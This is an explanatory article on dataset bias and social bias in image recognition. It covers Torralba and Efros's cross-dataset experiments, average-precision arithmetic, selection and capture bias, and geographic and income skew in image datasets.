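# Dataset bias and social bias in image recognition

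## Image datasets and the meanings of "bias"

Image recognition is the part of computer vision concerned with programs that name or locate the things in a picture. Most of these programs learn from an image dataset, a collection of pictures that people have given labels such as "car" or "person". Researchers usually test a program on pictures held back from the same dataset. A flaw in the dataset can therefore cause errors that the test does not reveal.

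Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset's images and labels and the visual world they should represent. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros named four forms of it in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*: selection bias, capture bias, category or label bias, and negative set bias. Social bias is a pattern in data, or in a model's behaviour, that demeans, stereotypes or disadvantages a group of people, and it is judged by moral or legal standards. The two often occur together and are both called "bias", which makes them easy to confuse.

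### How a classifier learns from pictures

A computer stores a colour picture as an array of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes such an array and returns a category, or class, from a fixed list. The rule that separates pictures of cars from other pictures is too complicated to write by hand, so engineers use supervised learning, in which a program finds the rule from examples, each an image paired with its correct label.

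The textbook by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, *Foundations of Computer Vision* (2024), treats learning as a search. As its chapter *Introduction to Learning* sets out, the designer first chooses a family F of candidate functions, which differ only in the values of some adjustable numbers, the parameters. The designer also chooses a loss L, a score that grows as a function's answers move away from the labels. The program then looks for the function f in the family with the lowest average loss over the N training examples:

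minimise (1/N) × the sum of L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all examples i,

where xᵢ is the i-th image and yᵢ its label. Nothing in this formula refers to cars, or to the world. It rewards agreement with the labels on the pictures supplied, by whatever means. If every picture in a collection that has grass and blue sky also has a horse in it, a function that detects grass and blue sky will do nicely as a horse classifier. *Object Recognition*, a later chapter of the same book, gives this as one of several shortcuts a classifier can take without ever locating the object.

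The examples used in the search make up the training set. To find out whether the function has learned anything more general than those examples, researchers run it on a test set, which the search did not use. This helps detect a function that has only memorised its examples, but it is much less effective against the horse shortcut, because the horses in a test set from the same collection will also be on grass.

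People define the categories in image datasets, and the boundaries are vague. A half-built car on an assembly line may or may not count as a car, and a pepper is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. Even so, each image is usually labeled as either containing a category or not. Images that contain the category are positive examples and the rest are negative examples, so a classifier learns what a car is partly from the images that count as "not a car".

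Recognition research has two basic tasks. In classification, a program decides whether an object appears anywhere in a picture. In detection, it must also locate each instance, normally by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. Researchers commonly count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. Detection involves far more negative examples than classification, because every patch that does not frame the object counts as one. When Torralba and Efros tested programs on cars and people, they used 50 positives and 1,000 negatives for classification, and 10 positives and 20,000 negatives for detection.

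### Average precision

Accuracy is a poor measure when only 0.05% of examples are positive, because a detector that labeled every example negative would be right 99.95% of the time. Researchers instead use average precision (AP), which measures how well a detector ranks positives above negatives.

The program gives each item a confidence score for the presence of the object, and the researcher picks a threshold above which a score counts as a "yes". Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the items containing the object that get a "yes". Lowering the threshold finds more of these items but usually also produces more false alarms, so recall rises while precision tends to fall. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall at every possible threshold. It ranges from 0 to 1, and papers often print it as a percentage.

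Suppose a test set has six pictures, three of them with cars, and a classifier ranks them as follows.

| Rank by score | Car in the picture? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | no | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | no | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 6 | yes | 3/6 | 3/3 |

Recall rises in three equal steps, at ranks 1, 3 and 6, where precision is 1, 0.67 and 0.5. AP is the average of these three values, about 0.72, if the area is computed in the simplest way. If the three cars had taken the top three ranks, AP would have been 1.

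AP depends on how rare the positives are. Ordering the items at random would give an AP of about 5% on the classification test just described and about 0.1% on the detection test, so AP figures can be compared between datasets only if the proportion of positives is similar.

### The target world and the dataset

We can describe dataset bias exactly with a little notation. Let c be the content of a scene, say a van parked outside a shop, and let v be the conditions under which someone photographs it (viewpoint, distance, light and framing). Content and conditions together produce an image x, and a person looks at the image and gives it a label y.

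Some combinations of these are common and others rare, and a probability distribution records how common each one is. Write p for the distribution in the target world, the population of scenes and images that the dataset ought to stand for, and q for the distribution in the dataset. Following the order in which a labelled picture comes about,

p(c, v, x, y) = p(c) · p(v | c) · p(x | c, v) · p(y | x),

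where the upright bar means "given". The first factor says how often each kind of scene occurs, the next how people come to see it, the next what image results, and the last what label the image should get for the task in hand. The distribution q breaks up in the same way. Dataset bias means that q differs from p, and the difference may sit in any of the factors.

Machine learning courses teach a closely related idea called distribution shift. The lecture notes *Distribution shift* define it as any difference between the distributions of the training data and the test data. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the simple example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. But here p is the distribution in the world, and a test set is just another collection of images. A training set and test set from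 the same source can match each other perfectly while both differ from p.

The word "systematic" in the definition excludes errors that arise only because a sample is small. Kate Saenko, a computer vision researcher, argued in a 2021 talk that every dataset is biased in some way, because a finite collection cannot hold all the variation in the world. In *Is My Dataset Biased?*, she gives the example of a pedestrian detector that was trained only on images of people on the pavement and may miss a jaywalker. Her argument is true, but it combines two problems with different solutions. A small sample drawn fairly from p will miss some things by chance, and a larger one will miss fewer. But if the photographers stood only where people keep to the pavement, another million pictures taken in the same way would not help. It is best to think of q as the distribution the collection procedure would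 produce if it ran forever, and to reserve "bias" for the difference between q and p that would remain.

Torralba and Efros acknowledged that a bias-free representation of the visual world makes little sense until someone specifies an observer and a task, since a wandering human and a wandering bird see very different things. They adopted a working definition that they thought most recognition datasets shared, in which the observer is a person in surroundings people typically encounter and the task is to detect common objects. Even with this definition, they noted, a dataset can't be compared directly with the visual world, because the record of the world needed for the comparison would itself be a biased dataset.

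The same images can be biased under one choice of p and unbiased under another. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, imagine a self-driving car whose training data all come from Pittsburgh. If the car will drive in Pittsburgh, the data may have no statistical bias. If it will drive throughout the United States, the data are badly biased, because the car may treat local customs as general ones. A claim of dataset bias is therefore incomplete unless it names the use for which the data are unfit, and many public arguments about biased datasets do not name one.

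### Three senses of the word

Many authors who write about bias in AI never define it, according to *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), and the implied meaning is often any pattern that causes problems. At least three other meanings in use are more specific.

In statistics, "bias" implies no blame. An estimate is biased if the procedure behind it tends to miss the true value in one direction. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical paper on whether algorithms can be biased, gives the example of a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a notice board. Tall people sign up, so the survey might put average height at 210 cm in a population where it is 170 cm, an error that wrongs nobody. Danks and London generalise this usage and define bias as any "deviation from a standard", with the true population value as one standard among several. Dataset bias, the gap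 between q and p, is bias in the statistical sense.

In ordinary speech and in law, bias means prejudice, or judging people by preconceptions instead of facts. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023), a review of systems that handle pictures and text together, defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. Stinson adopts Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 distinction between value-neutral bias and "bias of moral import". Bias of moral import is unfair discrimination, in which a system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Identifying this kind of bias requires judging which grounds are reasonable, which cannot be done by counting pictures.

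The remaining sense is specific to machine learning. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) explains that infinitely many functions fit any set of examples perfectly, but most are useless on new data because they have only memorised the examples. A learning method therefore has to prefer some functions to others before it sees any data. In 1980 Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias", which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). It is now usually called inductive bias. A method that considers only straight lines has a strong inductive bias, which helps greatly when the true relation is a line. But *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) observes that if the true relation is y = x², such a method will be inaccurate however much data it gets.

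Inductive bias is necessary, so calling a learning method biased in this sense is not a criticism. The bias is harmless in itself but can do harm in some applications. Stinson reports an example from k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into k groups by placing k centres so that the points lie as close to them as possible overall. If the data contain one large, spread-out group of people and one small group some way off, k-means with two centres can place both inside the large group, leaving everyone in the small group far from either. This puts the minority at a disadvantage, even though the rule of keeping the total distance low does not distinguish between groups.

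In June 2020, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, took roughly the view that prejudice in a recognition system is just statistical bias that affects people. A program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote. The program had learned from mostly white faces, and he said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. On this account, the distribution of the training data (q) differed from that of the images the system would be used on (p), and better training data would fix the problem.

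Stinson's reply uses an example from outside image recognition. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and the overwhelming majority of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names was accurate, so there was no error in the data to correct.

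If "bias" means deviation from any standard, it includes prejudice by definition, because a moral norm is a standard. Torralba and Efros had a narrower, statistical sense in mind. For that sense, it is harder to say whether every social bias in an image dataset is a gap between q and p, or whether a dataset with no such gap could still do wrong to people.

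## How the catalogue of dataset biases was established

Researchers had questioned recognition datasets before Torralba and Efros did. In 2006, *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, by Ponce, Berg and eleven colleagues including Torralba, examined the collections then in use. Its main example was Caltech-101, a set of about 9,000 pictures of 101 kinds of object, which had become the standard test for programs that tell many categories apart.

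Torralba had resized the pictures in each class to the same size and averaged them pixel by pixel. Many of the objects were still easy to recognise in the averages, because they sat in the middle of the frame in a stereotyped pose with little around them. If they had varied in position and pose, each average would have been a nearly uniform blur.

Scores on Caltech-101 rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006. The three best programs scored almost the same but used completely different models of an object category, so their scores were little help in judging which model was right. Ponce and colleagues suspected that researchers had simply had time to tune their programs to Caltech-101, which might be nearing the end of its "useful shelf life".

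They also reported on the 2005 PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, a competition to recognise motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people. The organisers supplied two test sets, one from the same sources as the training images and the other from new sources, such as Google image search and local photographs. Programs did worse on the second set. An experiment by Zhang and others suggested that one reason was reliance on backgrounds, as when a program recognises a horse by the grass around it. They trained a classifier using only the parts of each picture outside the object. This background was often enough to identify the category in the first test set, but the same method did little better than chance for bicycles in the second.

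### Why each new dataset was a reaction to the last

Torralba and Efros described the history of recognition datasets as a series of reactions. "Lena", a photograph that researchers digitised from *Playboy* in 1972, was a reaction to dull laboratory test images. COIL-100 showed a hundred household objects on a black background. Its makers wanted textured objects, such as medicine bottles, when research dealt mostly with staplers. The Corel stock photographs and the 15 Scenes collection introduced complicated backgrounds. Caltech-101 replaced professional photographs with hand-sorted pictures from Google.

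The next datasets were a response to Caltech-101, whose images centred on one object. Researchers gathered MSRC and LabelMe themselves to get scenes with many objects, and PASCAL VOC tightened the rules for training and testing. Researchers who thought all earlier datasets were too small then built Tiny Images, ImageNet and SUN09, which are very large collections from the internet.

Torralba and Efros saw progress from one dataset to the next, but also "a bit of a vicious cycle", in which each new dataset had much the same biases as the old ones in a different form. Caltech-101, for example, avoided Corel's professional polish but introduced a bias towards centred, isolated objects. Dataset designers could see the fault they were reacting to, but they had no general account of the kinds and sources of bias, and no routine test that might have revealed the next fault before release.

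Competition rewarded high scores on whichever dataset was current, so it did not supply such a test. Even the ranking could be meaningless, since a statistical test found no significant difference between the top eight programs in the 2010 PASCAL competition. The two researchers described the underlying problem in slides from their talk, which the University of Washington's *CSE 590V* (2011) seminar reproduced. In machine learning, they wrote, the dataset is the world, whereas in recognition it is a representation of the world. They added that datasets had so far been used to evaluate algorithms, and that nobody had dared to evaluate the datasets.

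### The "Name That Dataset" game

Torralba and Efros's first evaluation was a game in which players saw a few pictures from each of twelve well-known datasets and tried to match the pictures to the datasets. This ought to be very hard if all twelve are broad samples of the same visual world. In their own laboratories, most people got more than 75% right. They later reported that Lana Lazebnik won with a perfect score when visitors played the game at the 2011 conference where the paper appeared. Lazebnik was a co-author of the 2006 paper, and all these players knew the datasets from their work, so they might have succeeded by remembering particular pictures.

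Torralba and Efros trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a program with no prior exposure to the datasets, to identify which dataset an image came from. They used 1,000 random images from the training part of each dataset. A linear SVM gives each feature of an image a weight, adds up the weighted features, and places the boundary between two classes to leave the widest margin between them. Torralba and Efros tried four standard image summaries as features, the simplest of which was a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels. They tested the program on 300 images from the test part of each dataset and repeated the procedure 20 times.

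The best version named the right dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% (one in twelve) for guessing. Its accuracy was still rising when all the training images had been used. It mostly confused datasets of whole scenes with one another, and datasets of single objects with one another, particularly Caltech-101 with its successor Caltech-256.

The result shows that the datasets' distributions, q in the notation of the previous section, differ from one another. At least eleven of the twelve would have to be biased if they all had the same target world p, but they did not. Some of their makers wanted city streets, while others wanted countryside, single objects, or professional photographs, so a classifier could tell the datasets apart even if no one had made a mistake. Torralba and Efros accepted that these different aims accounted for much of the result.

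To reduce the problem, they repeated the experiment with cars alone, using five datasets that had bounding boxes around cars so that they could crop out most of the scene. The program still named the source dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The datasets' different aims are a weaker excuse for this result, because a dataset's examples of "car" are implicitly meant to represent cars in general. Later researchers have repeated the test on much larger collections, though *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) questions whether high accuracy shows that the pictures depict different things.

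### Training on one dataset and testing on another

An easily detected difference between datasets might not harm recognition, so the second evaluation measured cross-dataset generalisation, or how well a model trained on one dataset performs on another. Torralba and Efros complained that almost nobody published such results, although models should have generalised easily if the datasets were truly representative.

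They chose six datasets in active use (SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC) and two categories that all six contained, "car" and "person". For each dataset, they trained on 500 positive and 2,000 negative examples for classification, and on 100 positives and 1,000 negatives for detection. These were the largest numbers the smallest datasets allowed. They deliberately used ordinary methods, with off-the-shelf image features and an SVM to separate positives from negatives. Each figure below is the AP for "car" classification, as a percentage, averaged over 20 runs.

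| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** |

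Columns are test sets, and the bold diagonal holds the "self" scores, where training and test images come from the same dataset. In the ImageNet row, the classifier scores 57.4 on ImageNet and 11.4, 29.6, 36.0, 52.3 and 42.7 on the other five datasets. The mean of those five is 34.4, so the percentage drop is (57.4 − 34.4) / 57.4, or 40%.

Each column holds the test set fixed and varies the training data. On SUN09, the classifier trained on SUN09 scores 28.2, while the other five score between 7.5 and 14.7, with a mean of 10.6. Random ordering would score about 5, so the classifier trained on Caltech-101, which is almost perfect on its own test set, has learned very little that helps it find a car in a SUN09 scene.

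Across the whole table, the average falls from 53.4 on the diagonal to 27.5 off it, a drop of 48%. Torralba and Efros remarked that a loss of this size would take a program from first place in the PASCAL competition to near the bottom. Among the four more varied datasets alone, the average still falls from 38.7 to 22.6, or by 42%, so the extreme scores of Caltech-101 and MSRC do not explain the drop.

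The other experiments had similar results. "Person" classification fell from 43.7 to 23.4 and "person" detection from 71.1 to 45.6. "Car" detection fell from 72.4 to 44.8. The paper reports this as a 48% drop, but the drop calculated from those two averages is 38%.

Torralba and Efros considered the objection that a better algorithm might have learned what a car is from the same pictures. People learn to see in surroundings that are just as limited, and their vision adapts to new ones. Torralba and Efros replied that some gaps in a dataset would cause any reasonable algorithm to fail. If every "car" in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, nothing in it shows that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

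In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) ran similar tests with features from a neural network already trained on a very large image collection. They trained a car classifier on ETH80, a laboratory collection that includes toy cars, and tested it on real cars in the MSRCORID dataset. Its AP was about 25 with older features and 93.5 with the network's. A cow classifier trained and tested on the same two datasets scored only 4.1 even with the network's features. So weak features may well have caused part of the loss in 2011, but better features did not remove it for every category.

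### Why some scores rose on foreign data

Some classifiers for "person" scored higher on other datasets than on the one they were trained on. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and an average of 33.9 on the other datasets, which the paper reports as a drop of −63%. The figure for the classifier trained on PASCAL was −31%.

The explanation lies in the test sets. The last column below gives the score of a classifier trained on the test set's own dataset.

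| "Person" test set | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the same dataset as the test |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| LabelMe | 11.1 | 26.6 |
| PASCAL | 11.8 | 20.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 76.7 | 99.6 |
| MSRC | 61.0 | 78.4 |

The ImageNet classifier's mean on the five other test sets is about 63% higher than its score on ImageNet, but this gain comes entirely from Caltech-101 and MSRC, where people were easy to find. On the other three test sets its mean is 10.6, about half its ImageNet score. On all five, it does worse than the classifier trained on images from the test set's own dataset. Those classifiers have a mean of 48.3, and the ImageNet classifier's mean is about 30% lower. Ponce and colleagues had seen the same effect in the PASCAL background experiments, where performance improved if the test images were easier than the training images and dropped sharply if they were harder.

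The percentage drop for a single dataset therefore depends on both how well its classifier generalises and how hard its own test set is compared with the others. The averages for the whole table avoid this problem because each test set counts equally in the diagonal and off-diagonal averages. The fall from 53.4 to 27.5 for cars is therefore much better evidence than any individual row.

There is another fault in the measure, which is that a high home score counts against a dataset. In the car table, PASCAL has a drop of only 7% and ImageNet one of 40%, so PASCAL appears to generalise far better. But on all four of the test sets that are foreign to both, the ImageNet classifier scores higher. Tommasi and colleagues objected that a 75% drop from a perfect score does not mean the same as a 75% drop from a score of 25. They proposed a measure based on the plain difference between the home score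 and the mean of the others:

CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Self − Mean others) / 100)).

A CD value above 0.5 indicates bias. CD keeps more information about the home score, but it does not correct for unequal test sets. For the ImageNet "person" classifier, the difference is −13.2 and CD is about 0.47, which would count as no sign of bias. Comparing scores within a column, as in the table above, is simpler and avoids this problem.

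### The market value of a training example

If data from another dataset are worse than native data, how much worse are they? Torralba and Efros expressed the answer as an exchange rate. Write AP(i→j, n) for the average precision on the test set of dataset j after training on n examples from dataset i. The value α of an example from i, in the "market" of j, is the number for which

AP(j→j, n) = AP(i→j, n/α).

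It takes n/α foreign examples to replace n native ones, so if α is 0.5, two foreign examples replace one native example.

For α to be a single number, it must not depend on n. In their car detection experiments, the logarithm of the error, 1 − AP, fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of n rose. Suppose the lines for native and foreign data have the same slope, so that the native error is A·n^(−b) and the foreign error is B·n^(−b). Setting the native error with n examples equal to the foreign error with n/α examples gives

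A·n^(−b) = B·(n/α)^(−b) = B·α^b·n^(−b),

and therefore α = (A/B)^(1/b). The n cancels. On a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, α is the sideways distance between the two curves, and this is how they estimated it. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the size of the dataset and one number cannot describe it.

On the PASCAL test, a training image of a car from SUN09 was worth 0.72 of one from PASCAL, one from ImageNet 0.40, one from LabelMe 0.26, and one from Caltech-101 nothing. The values were not symmetrical, since a PASCAL image was worth 0.88 of an ImageNet image on the ImageNet test. Images from other datasets were always worth less than images from the dataset being tested, although a more varied dataset could in principle be more useful per image. "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" attributes the result to strong biases in the data.

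PASCAL VOC 2007 supplied 1,250 car examples, and a modest improvement, perhaps 10 points of AP, would take about ten times as many. The paper works out how many LabelMe examples would be needed instead.

(1/0.26) × 1,250 × 10 ≈ 48,077,

which they round to 50,000. If the tenfold total includes the 1,250 examples already in hand, only 11,250 more are needed, and the answer is about 43,000. The practical conclusion is the same either way.

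Another line of the paper's table, the "basket of currencies", averages the values in each market, giving results between 0.20 and 0.58. These averages include the native dataset at its full value of 1. Without it, the mean over all the foreign pairs is about 0.31. The paper concluded that using such data to train programs for the real world was "better than nothing, but not by much". That goes a little beyond the measurements, because the paper measured each dataset's value only relative to the others.

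The exchange rate is also a safer guide to replacing native data than to supplementing it, because adding foreign examples can lower performance. That could not happen if each one were worth a positive fraction of a native example. In 2012 Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, trained car classifiers on four datasets separately and then on all four together. Tested on the same four datasets, the separate classifiers averaged an AP of 74.3 and the pooled one 69.9, despite its larger training set. On PASCAL, AP fell from 65.0 to 59.0.

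### How firmly the four categories stand

The 2011 paper gives the catalogue in one paragraph, directly after the cross-dataset results. Torralba and Efros asked why there was so little generalisation when most of the datasets came from the same source, the internet. They answered that there were "likely several culprits" and named the four biases. They offered these biases as explanations for the drops in performance and did not derive them from the experiments. A fall in AP does not identify its cause, because a difference in any factor of q can produce it.

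The support for each explanation varies. For selection bias, Torralba and Efros cited the naming game and the visible preferences of different datasets. They said there was "probably" some capture bias, but that it might be similar across datasets, in which case it could not explain much of a drop in performance between them. For label bias, they cited earlier work and gave examples such as "grass" and "lawn", but they tested no categories of that kind. Their experiments used "car" and "person", which are among the least disputed labels in the field, and so were unlikely to reveal it. They ran a separate experiment only for negative set bias, changing the negative test images and keeping everything else the same.

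The 2011 paper ends with advice on reducing "each type of bias", but covers only selection, capture and negative set bias, not label bias. This may be why later accounts often list only three of the four biases. Khosla and colleagues, who included both Torralba and Efros, gave selection, capture and negative set bias as examples of what the earlier experiments had found. The survey *Salient Object Detection* (2014) credits the 2011 paper with the same three. The missing advice doesn't explain why Tommasi and colleagues list capture, label and negative bias but leave out selection. Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on bias in visual datasets*, report all four and then reduce them to three of their own (selection, framing and label bias), treating negative set bias as a mixture of selection and label bias.

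The list was still not settled in 2011. Efros (2011), in *The Promise and Peril of Big Data*, a set of summer-school slides that covers the same study, used the headings "Sampling Bias", "Photographer Bias" and "Social Bias". The slides illustrated "Social Bias" with Jason Salavon's artwork "100 Special Moments" and a graph of the years in which people named Mildred or Lisa were likely to have been born. "Social" here referred to the customs that shape photographs and names, not to harm to a group, which is the subject of much later work on discrimination.

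The 2011 experiments include people only as an object class, like cars. Fabbrizzi and colleagues note this focus on objects and extend their own survey to discrimination against protected groups. Torralba and Efros did not break down the "person" results by sex, age, skin colour or any other attribute, and the overall score could not have revealed a difference between groups. If 5 of the 50 people in a test set belonged to a minority, and a classifier ranked the other 45 above all 1,000 pictures without a person and those 5 below them, its AP would be about 90%, higher than all but two of the 36 "person" classification scores in the paper.

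## Selection bias and capture bias

Selection bias and capture bias both enter a dataset before anyone labels a picture. As before, c stands for a scene's content, v for the conditions under which someone photographs it, and p and q for the distributions in the target world and the dataset. Selection bias means that q(c) differs from p(c), so some kinds of scene or subject appear more or less often in the dataset than in the world. Capture bias means that q(v | c) differs from p(v | c) because people photograph subjects in habitual ways, which can happen even when the subjects appear as often in the dataset as in the world.

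Torralba and Efros saw both biases in the car pictures that their program could most easily trace to a dataset. ImageNet's were often of racing cars, while Caltech-101's were strongly skewed towards side views. A dataset of only racing cars, photographed from all the angles at which people see them, would have selection bias, and correcting it would require pictures of other cars. Capture bias would appear in a dataset of family cars of every make, in the same proportions as on the road, if they were always photographed from the side. The photographer could correct it by photographing the same cars from other angles.

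Counting views across a whole dataset makes it easy to mistake selection bias for capture bias. Suppose 99% of cars are family cars, which people see from the side 20% of the time, and 1% are racing cars, which they see from the side 80% of the time. Side views then make up 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 80% = 20.6% of all views. A dataset that is half racing cars, with each type photographed exactly as people see it, will have 50% side views. The whole excess comes from selection bias, because q(v | c) equals p(v | c) for both types of car. Finding capture bias requires comparing viewpoints within each kind of subject.

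### When the subject fixes the viewpoint

Selection bias and capture bias are harder to distinguish when choosing a subject also means choosing a viewpoint. For example, a photographer who collects pictures of radiator grilles has to stand in front of the car. If the content is "a car", the pictures have capture bias because they show cars only from the front. If the content is "a radiator grille", the front is the normal view, and any bias is selection bias from choosing grilles over other things. The combined distribution q(c, v) is the same in both descriptions, which differ only in how they divide it.

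A workable rule is that conditions are whatever can differ between two photographs of the same unmoved objects, such as camera position, camera settings and light, and everything else is content. Under this rule, the grille pictures have capture bias if the dataset is supposed to represent cars, since the rest of each car was there to photograph. A dataset with a narrow range of viewpoints can still be free of capture bias. If spectators at a motor race can only watch from the stands, pictures from the stands match p(v | c) for that audience. They match a driver's view poorly, so whether they have capture bias also depends on the target world.

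### How selection bias enters

Keyword search is a common source of selection bias. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) reports that the makers of most public classification datasets started with a list of English words and searched the web for pictures with those tags. This misses pictures tagged in other languages and things for which English has no word. Even an exact translation can bring up different pictures, because an Indian wedding looks very different from an American one. DeVries and colleagues showed this with Flickr searches in English and Hindi, but only through selected examples. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) measures how the places in captions vary by language. In Re-LAION, a huge collection of web images with captions, South America accounts for 26.4% of the places in Spanish captions and 1.8%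 of those in English ones.

Collecting images from a single source also causes selection bias, because the dataset takes on the make-up of that source. Many older datasets drew heavily on Flickr, and many newer ones on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Using a different crawler may not help much. Basu and colleagues compared two datasets from Common Crawl with one that Google collected using its own crawlers, and 12 of the 15 most frequent countries were the same in all three.

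Dataset makers then filter what they have collected. They often keep only pictures with English captions, or discard pairs whose picture and text match poorly according to a model such as CLIP. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the English filter by training the same kind of model, SigLIP, on English-only pairs and on pairs from the whole world with the captions translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs. The English-only models did better on ImageNet (70.4% against 68.2%) but worse at naming landmarks around the world (43.8% against 49.5%). One of them mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. Checking only ImageNet would have suggested that the filter improved the data.

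Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that CLIP filtering disproportionately removed material from less represented cultures, even in a collection of 100 billion image-text pairs. This is probably because CLIP gives higher scores to the kinds of picture that were common in its own training data.

### Where the pictures come from

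Shankar, Halpern and colleagues made the first widely known measurements of geographic skew in *No Classification without Representation* (2017). They used web addresses, text and other clues to identify the country of origin of about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Google's Open Images dataset. Of these, more than 32% came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. China and India, the two most populous countries, supplied 1% and 2%. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could locate came from the United States.

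They also tested whether the skew affected recognition. Workers in Hyderabad, India, searched the web for pictures that matched given labels and came from a community they identified with. Classifiers trained on ImageNet and Open Images were much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard test sets. The ImageNet classifier often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. Web search itself relies partly on image classifiers, so the test may have left out the pictures that are hardest to classify.

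Those figures describe datasets from 2011 and 2016. Basu and colleagues studied current web-scale datasets, sampling up to a million pictures of each of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, from each English dataset. A language model found the place names in the captions and matched them to countries, and a classifier removed pictures that did not show the intended thing. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48.0% of the pictures, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, a country's share of the pictures correlated much more strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) than with its population (0.26).

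Rich countries may have more of the things in question, so a skew towards them is not automatically a bias. Basu and colleagues therefore used sources such as United Nations statistics to find how eight of the 20 things are distributed across countries. They called a country under-represented if its share of the dataset was less than two-thirds of its share in the world, and over-represented if it was more than one and a half times as large. For houses, 47.5% of countries were under-represented and 14.5% over-represented. Across all eight things, an average of 33.8% were under-represented and 32.4% over-represented. Their method estimates q(c)/p(c), the direct comparison with the world that Torralba and Efros had ruled out. Official statistics make this comparison possible, but only for features that governments count, such as the country a house is in.

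The captions are the weak point, because more than half named no place, including 83% of the kitchen captions in Re-LAION. People may well name a place more often on holiday than at home, in which case the pictures with known locations would not be typical of the rest.

Country totals can also hide selection bias within a country. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its pictures are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges. A dataset could have the right number of Norwegian pictures and still show only a small part of what the country looks like.

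### Household objects and income

DeVries and colleagues examined differences in income using Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that includes each family's monthly consumption. They tested five commercial recognition services and one publicly available model on pictures of 117 kinds of household object. They counted an answer as correct if a human judge found the right object among the system's first five guesses.

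Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems identified soap in a Nepalese home as food. DeVries and colleagues thought accuracy differed mainly because the objects themselves looked different and appeared in different surroundings. For example, some toothbrushes were in homes without a bathroom.

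Those systems date from February 2019. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but the gap between rich and poor homes remains. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a large vision model from Meta, reports Dollar Street-style results by income and region for that model and two predecessors.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Gap, high minus low | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
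| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 74.0 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 |

The figures are percentages. The 23% drop reported in the paper for low-income homes is the 21.3-point gap divided by the high-income score. The gap has narrowed slowly with each model, but DINOv3 still does much worse on low-income homes than SEERv2 did on medium-income ones. These figures do not show that the gap has doubled since 2019, because DeVries and colleagues used different categories, income bands and scoring.

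*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2% between two versions of a model, but with very little or no benefit in the results by income. *STAMP* (2026), a method that predicts how well models will do on unfamiliar data, was tested on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models it favoured did better for every income group, but the gains were larger for richer households.

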